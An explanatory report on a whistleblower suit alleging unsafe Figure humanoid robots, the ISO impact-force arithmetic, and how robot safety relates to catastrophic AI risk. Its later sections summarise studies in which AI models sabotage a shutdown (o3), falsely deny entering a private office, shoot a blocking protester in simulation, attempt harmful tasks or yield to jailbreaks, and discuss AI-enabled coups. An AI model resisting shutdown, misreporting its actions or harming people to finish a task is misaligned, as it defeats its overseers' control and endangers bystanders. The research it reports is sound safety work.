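Commentary on the lawsuit gives very different figures for the force needed to fracture a human skull. Failure First, a website on AI and robot failures, gives roughly 500 to 700 newtons of focused impact. Stork.AI's *Figure AI's Robot Cover-Up* gives 3,000 to 10,000 newtons. Neither is a scientific source, and Stork.AI's article is inconsistent about the depth of the gash in the refrigerator, giving a quarter of an inch in one place and three-quarters in another. Experiments on cadavers have generally found that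 fracturing the forehead takes thousands of newtons, and that the thinner bone at the side of the head takes less. A small, hard object can break through bone at a lower force than a broad one.

All three rows of the table are consistent with what Gruendel says if Failure First's figures are used. With Stork.AI's figures, only the thigh row is consistent, and only if the skull breaks near the bottom of the range, but a thigh limit is not a sensible way to judge a blow to the head. His two statements can both be true, but they are easiest to reconcile if he assumed a concentrated blow or a weak part of the skull. If he meant a broad blow to the forehead, at least one of the figures probably needs correcting.

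To do better, an outsider would need to know which part of the body the test represented, how large the contact area was and how long the contact lasted. The body part alone can change the result by a factor of two. ISO/TS 15066 treats the body as a mass on a spring, which gives a peak force of

F = v × √(μ × k)

Here v is the impact speed, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ combines the robot's moving mass, m_r, with the body part's mass, m_p, through 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_p. The specification models the head as 4.4 kg with a stiffness of 150 newtons per millimetre, and the chest as 40 kg with 25 newtons per millimetre. If the robot's arm acted like a 3 kg mass (an invented figure), it would have to move at about 5 m/s to hit the head with 2,600 newtons. At that speed, it would hit the chest with about 1,300 newtons. A boxer's fist can move faster than 5 m/s, so the robot would not need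 superhuman speed to produce a force in the table's first row.

It would also help to know whether the robot's normal software lets it move as fast as it did in the tests. A test at the motors' limit shows the hardest the robot could hit someone if its software malfunctioned, as Gruendel says it did beside the refrigerator, but not how hard it would hit someone in ordinary use.

If the figures are exactly right, they would rule out collaborative operation at that speed, but not cooperative safety, which depends on avoiding contact. Forklifts can also crush people, so warehouses keep people away from them. But avoiding contact relies heavily on the robot's ability to detect people, and Gruendel alleges that Figure's robots could not do so reliably.

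### What Gruendel has to prove

DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), an analysis by a French law firm, sets out three claims, all under California law.

The first claim relies on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, even if they are mistaken. The protection covers complaints made inside the company. Gruendel has to show that his warnings contributed to his dismissal. Figure would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons.

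Section 98.6 protects employees who complain about working conditions. If an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected complaint, the law presumes retaliation until the employer gives evidence of another reason. The 90 days before Gruendel's dismissal on 2 September began on 4 June, so the presumption could cover everything he wrote after the July tests.

The third claim is wrongful termination in violation of public policy. Judges developed this doctrine to protect people whose dismissal undermines an important public interest, such as workplace safety. A former xAI engineer brought the same three claims, plus one under unfair competition law, in Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026).

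All three claims depend on why Figure dismissed Gruendel. He could win even if later tests showed that the robot was harmless, as long as his fears were reasonable when he voiced them. If Figure proved that it would have dismissed him for poor work anyway, he could lose even if he was right about every hazard. He is asking for lost pay and benefits, damages for harm to his career, statutory penalties, punitive damages and legal fees, none of which would require Figure to change a robot.

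Gruendel's case may never require a court to examine a robot's engineering as closely as an injury suit would. Assembly Magazine describes an injury suit against Tesla over a factory robot, which was not a humanoid. The plaintiff, Hinterdobler, alleges that the robot struck him with the force of a counterweight of roughly 8,000 pounds (3,600 kg) and knocked him unconscious. He says Tesla failed to make sure the robot was stable and without power before anyone took it apart, and he is seeking about $51 million. To decide that case, a court would have to examine how the robot moved and what should have prevented it.

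### Figure's reply and the state of the case

A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that Gruendel was "terminated for poor performance" and that his allegations were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". The statement included no company test results, so it does not help readers judge the force figures.

The explanation fits poorly with the raise Gruendel received about five weeks before his dismissal, and it differs from the reason he says Figure gave him at the time. Lawyers for dismissed employees often cite a change of explanation as evidence that neither reason is the real one. Figure could answer that Adcock, to whom Gruendel reported, thought less of his work than the vice-president did. It could also answer that a company changing direction may decide an employee no longer suits it and describe that as poor performance.

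By early December 2026, a little over a year after Gruendel sued, there appeared to be no public report of a ruling, or of a formal answer or counterclaim from Figure. Figure may well have responded in court, since much of what happens in a lawsuit goes unreported.

The most useful evidence for people outside the case would be the documents behind the allegations: the July test report, messages about the two near misses, the file on the emergency stop, and both versions of the safety plan. Each side can demand such records from the other before trial, and some could become public if the case goes to trial. But many employment cases settle before then, often on confidential terms. Even if the July test report became public, it would describe Figure 02, not the newer, partly padded Figure 03. Anyone deciding whether to let a Figure 03 into their home would learn more from published impact tests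 on that model than from a verdict on why Figure dismissed Gruendel.

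## Whether preventing injuries also reduces catastrophic AI risk

Gruendel warned that a robot could break a person's skull, whereas catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, including mass casualties or a permanent loss of human control to AI. Some safeguards reduce both risks, because general AI models have begun to control robots and thousands of robots may run the same software. But a robot that is safe to stand beside can still carry out a harmful plan, and an AI could cause catastrophic harm without a robot.

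### How the two risks differ

| | Injury by a robot | Catastrophe from advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Usual cause | A fault, such as a fall or a failure to detect someone | A person's harmful intent, or an AI pursuing a goal its makers did not want |
| Scale | One or a few people | Very many people, perhaps with no recovery |
| Independence | Worn parts fail one robot at a time | Copies of a model share its flaws |
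| Resistance to correction | None, though a stopped robot may fall over | Possible |

Functional safety assumes that the robot's AI cannot influence the safety controller and that faults, such as a worn contactor, are not deliberate. But an AI pursuing a goal might behave better during an inspection than at other times, and it might also try to avoid being switched off.

Experiments have produced mild forms of this behaviour. In 2025 Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow it, and sabotaged it much more often without that instruction.

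A separate controller that cuts power to a robot's motors would work regardless of what the AI model did, as long as the model could not alter the controller or its sensors. This is harder to guarantee for a balancing robot, which needs software to reach a safe position, and for Digit 5, whose safety system uses AI to detect people.

### One flaw in every robot

Suppose a company runs 10,000 robots, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone on a given day (invented figures). If the failures are independent, the fleet injures about one person a day and will almost never injure more than 50 in a day. Now suppose the only danger is a software flaw that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of making every robot injure someone. The long-run average is the same, but 10,000 injuries happen on a single day, about once every 27 years.

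A failure rate per hour cannot distinguish between these two fleets. Machinery standards make engineers look for common causes of failure, but mainly those that affect a single machine, such as a power surge that disables both channels of its emergency stop.

Self-driving cars have already had a failure of this kind. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) while trying to pull over. Cruise recalled all 950 of its vehicles because they had the same software. Pulling over was supposed to make the car safe, much as sitting down is supposed to make Digit 5 safe.

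Companies can reduce the danger by sending each update to a few robots first and by putting the stop function where no remote update can reach it. In 2022, Elon Musk suggested giving Tesla's humanoid a chip that would stop the robot on a spoken command and that nobody could change remotely. Such a chip would help against a bad update, an intruder and, to some extent, a disobedient AI, so it is one of the clearest examples of a safeguard that helps prevent both injuries and catastrophes.

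### What general AI models do with a robot

Language models can now direct robots, but they are too slow to keep one upright. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) estimated that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, while models without extended reasoning issue 0.2 to 0.4. Even with the simulation paused between commands, no model got a collapsed Unitree G1 to stand. Models did much better when they gave high-level instructions to a pretrained controller, which moved the joints.

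This division of labour explains much of the gap between the two kinds of safety. The lower layer largely determines whether the robot falls on someone, and the upper layer determines where it goes and why. Contact limits and stopping tests apply mainly to the lower layer. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers of humanoids must also ask whether the robot should act at all, and under whose authority.

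The upper layer is improving quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) tested models on a simulated G1 with ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised each task for five episodes, then attempted it in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Every model reached its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package. But only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. The success criteria concern objects, such as how much water the robot spills, so the scores do not show whether a person nearby would be safe.

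Other experiments test whether a model recognises a harmful instruction. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) used text prompts to ask language models whether various robot tasks were acceptable and feasible. Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm, and the models overwhelmingly approved taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. No robot carried out the tasks, and developers have since replaced the models.

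Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark uses a similar method. Sermanet and colleagues built it partly from hospital injury reports and images of real scenes (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025). A model judges whether an instruction is desirable in a given situation, sometimes using a set of written rules called a "constitution". The highest agreement with human judgement was 84.3%, achieved with automatically generated rules. A later version added videos of safe situations becoming unsafe.

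The newest version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, tests whether people can use prompts to bypass the safeguards on a robot's model. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), Google reported 99.5% resistance for its Gemini 4 Argon model. But if each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 140 attempts.

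Refusals were much rarer and offered little protection in RoboHarm, a benchmark from the organisation Robocurve that used real two-armed robots. Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026) reports that three AI systems received five hazardous tasks and gave 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials. Twenty of those came from one model refusing one task. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) gives a rate that would leave only nine of the 300 trials without an attempt. Both counts can be right only if some systems refused a task and attempted it in the same trial, or if the 97% covers a different set of trials.

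*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) compared how five Claude models behaved in text and when controlling a simulated robot in the same six situations. In text they were nearly always safe and honest. When controlling the robot, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In 62 of 100 runs, Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office when it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these are not everyday rates.

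The researchers attribute many of the failures to models misunderstanding their surroundings, an ordinary safety problem that better perception might fix. The false denials are more relevant to catastrophic risk, because people cannot correct an AI that misreports what it has done.

*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested models controlling a simulated armed delivery robot. In one scene, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs, then carried on with the delivery. In another, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker in 20 of 30 runs. Some people might defend the second shooting as protecting the worker, but in the first, the model shot someone who was in the way of its task. Three other models never shot anyone, though 30 runs of a scene without a shooting rule out only rates above about 10% for that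 scene. Few delivery robots will carry guns, but a heavy robot can injure people without one.

### Safeguards that serve both aims

The strongest candidate for a measure that both prevents injuries and reduces catastrophic risk is a stop that works even when the AI is wrong. The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* recommends a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. Both would protect people whether the model had made a mistake or was following a harmful plan, as long as the robot could tell where people were and could stop without falling on them.

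Incident reporting could also serve both aims, since the same records could reveal a failing part or a model that disobeys. Cruise later paid penalties for leaving the dragging out of reports to regulators, so a reporting rule needs someone to check the reports. According to *open questions in physical ai safety*, a robot's log records what the AI believed, which may differ from what happened. A report based only on Fable 5.1's account would have missed most of its visits to the private office. Fixed cameras or a separate recorder would be more reliable.

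Independent testing helps only if the testers look for the right failures. In *Embodied AI*, a policy paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) call for mandatory certification before deployment, but they doubt that laboratories used to checking materials and locking mechanisms can carry it out. Measuring impact forces does not show whether a robot's model would follow a criminal's instructions, and testers who examine language models for dangerous behaviour may know little about robot falls.

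How often a robot makes mistakes matters both for preventing injuries and for reducing catastrophic AI risk. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. Most would be harmless, but a success rate that looks excellent in a benchmark may be far too low for a hospital.

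### Robots and the seizure of power

An AI could cause a catastrophe without a body, for example by attacking computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Limits on how hard a robot may press or hit a person would not prevent this. Even people who want more research on robot safety do not usually expect humanoids to attack humanity, and *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* explicitly does not claim that one will end the world.

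The argument for taking robots seriously is that AI still depends on people to maintain the power stations, data centres and chip factories it needs. An AI that turned on people would lose that support, and an AI would usually have to persuade someone to carry out physical tasks for it. *the case for physical ai safety* argues that robots would remove this dependence. It cites a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini directed a man to a storage unit at Miami's airport to stage an accident. If true, the allegation also shows that an AI can seek human help without waiting for robots. Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson argue more optimistically that robots could remove the limits human labour sets on what people can build.

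Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has developed both concerns. Its *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes AI first directing human workers, then robots building more robots with little human labour. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that anyone seizing power has so far needed many people to cooperate, and that soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Machines, including robots, that reliably obeyed one leader would remove that check, and the result could be catastrophic even if the leader never lost control of them.

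Perlo and colleagues also briefly mention a coup as a possible result of companies gaining too much power. They found a serious lack of rules on concentration of power, whether for conventional robots, autonomous vehicles or software agents.

Some researchers doubt that robots will improve or spread so fast. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people and organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that companies train robot hands mainly on video, without data on touch, which human skill depends on. Neither work was a direct reply to Forethought, but both give reasons to expect more time to respond.

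The dishwasher results fit Brooks's view, but the trend is less reassuring. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second among all robot-control systems. The top model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a benchmark with real robots, at about 30 minutes and $115 per success. Playground calculates that the best model would complete nine in ten within a year if progress continued at the rate seen since September. That is a bold extrapolation from less than three months of progress, and most of the gain came from two models released eight days apart.

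Humanoids are also still rare. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of about 82,000 shipments in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024. The 2026 figure would be one new humanoid for about every 44,000 people in the world's workforce. Other robots matter for catastrophic risk too, since *Robot-Use Agents* suggests that AI agents may soon be able to use any robot connected to the internet.

Preventing injuries could even increase catastrophic AI risk. Barriers limit how many robots a warehouse can hold, so robots that are safe without barriers would spread faster. This is a poor reason to leave workers at risk, but it means that preventing injuries does not necessarily make a catastrophe less likely.

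Standards bodies largely don't address catastrophic AI risk. ISO 10218 and the draft ISO 25785-1 cover hazards from industrial robots, and the IEEE group's proposed tests cover balance, loads and contact. Makers occasionally mention larger dangers. In 2022 Agility, Boston Dynamics, Unitree and three other companies pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. In October 2025 Musk told Tesla's investors that he was uncomfortable building a "robot army" without a strong influence over it. He was worried about losing control of the company, whereas Forethought worries that one person might command such an army at all.

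### What the law covers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also do one of the following:

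- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Gruendel's case would not qualify under the law. Figure dismissed him four months before it took effect, and his warnings were about injuries to individuals. Accidental blows from a robot would not normally count as assault, even if a software flaw caused 51 of them.

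Figure was probably not a frontier developer either. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and Figure said in 2025 that it had built Helix on an open model with 7 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so a model of that size would need about 2.4 quadrillion tokens to reach the threshold, while developers at the time used tens of trillions. An employee of OpenAI or Google who feared that a model would direct a fleet of robots to attack people would have a much better claim.

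Devin Kim's suit against xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, is closer to the concerns behind SB 53. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that the company's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", including spreading weapons of mass destruction. He says his supervisor fired him in September 2025, just before he was to give the company's leaders a presentation on AI safety. xAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

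Kim's legal claims largely match Gruendel's, but Kim filed in state court in Santa Clara County, according to a law firm's summary, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. Both men lost their jobs before SB 53 took effect, so they depend on general whistleblower protections.

Kim may find it harder to connect his warnings to a breach of law. Employers have a legal duty to keep their workplaces safe, so an engineer who sees a robot nearly kick a colleague can easily cite a rule. It is less clear how existing law applies to a chatbot that might one day help somebody build a weapon, which may be why Kim's complaint emphasises unlawful acts that the company was certain to commit.

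The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closer to connecting injury prevention with catastrophic AI risk. Makers can assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must assess safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", even if the maker follows a recognised standard. The regulation does not define this term, so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before sale. The answer could determine whether Agility can sell Digit 5 in Europe without an outside assessment of the robot's ability to detect people.

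Perlo and colleagues note that the regulation also bars self-evolving machines from acting beyond their "defined task and movement space" and requires that it be possible to correct them at all times to keep them safe. The second requirement is very close to what researchers worried about loss of control want from advanced AI. But Perlo and colleagues point out that the regulation doesn't make clear who should correct the machines, or whether correction means intervening in real time, sending an update or something else.

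The regulation also requires makers to keep data on safety decisions for a year. A maker that does this also satisfies the EU's AI Act, which requires at least six months, although Perlo and colleagues say the two requirements contradict each other. If a robot's AI can misreport its own actions, whether the data come from the AI or from an independent recorder matters more than how long the maker keeps them.
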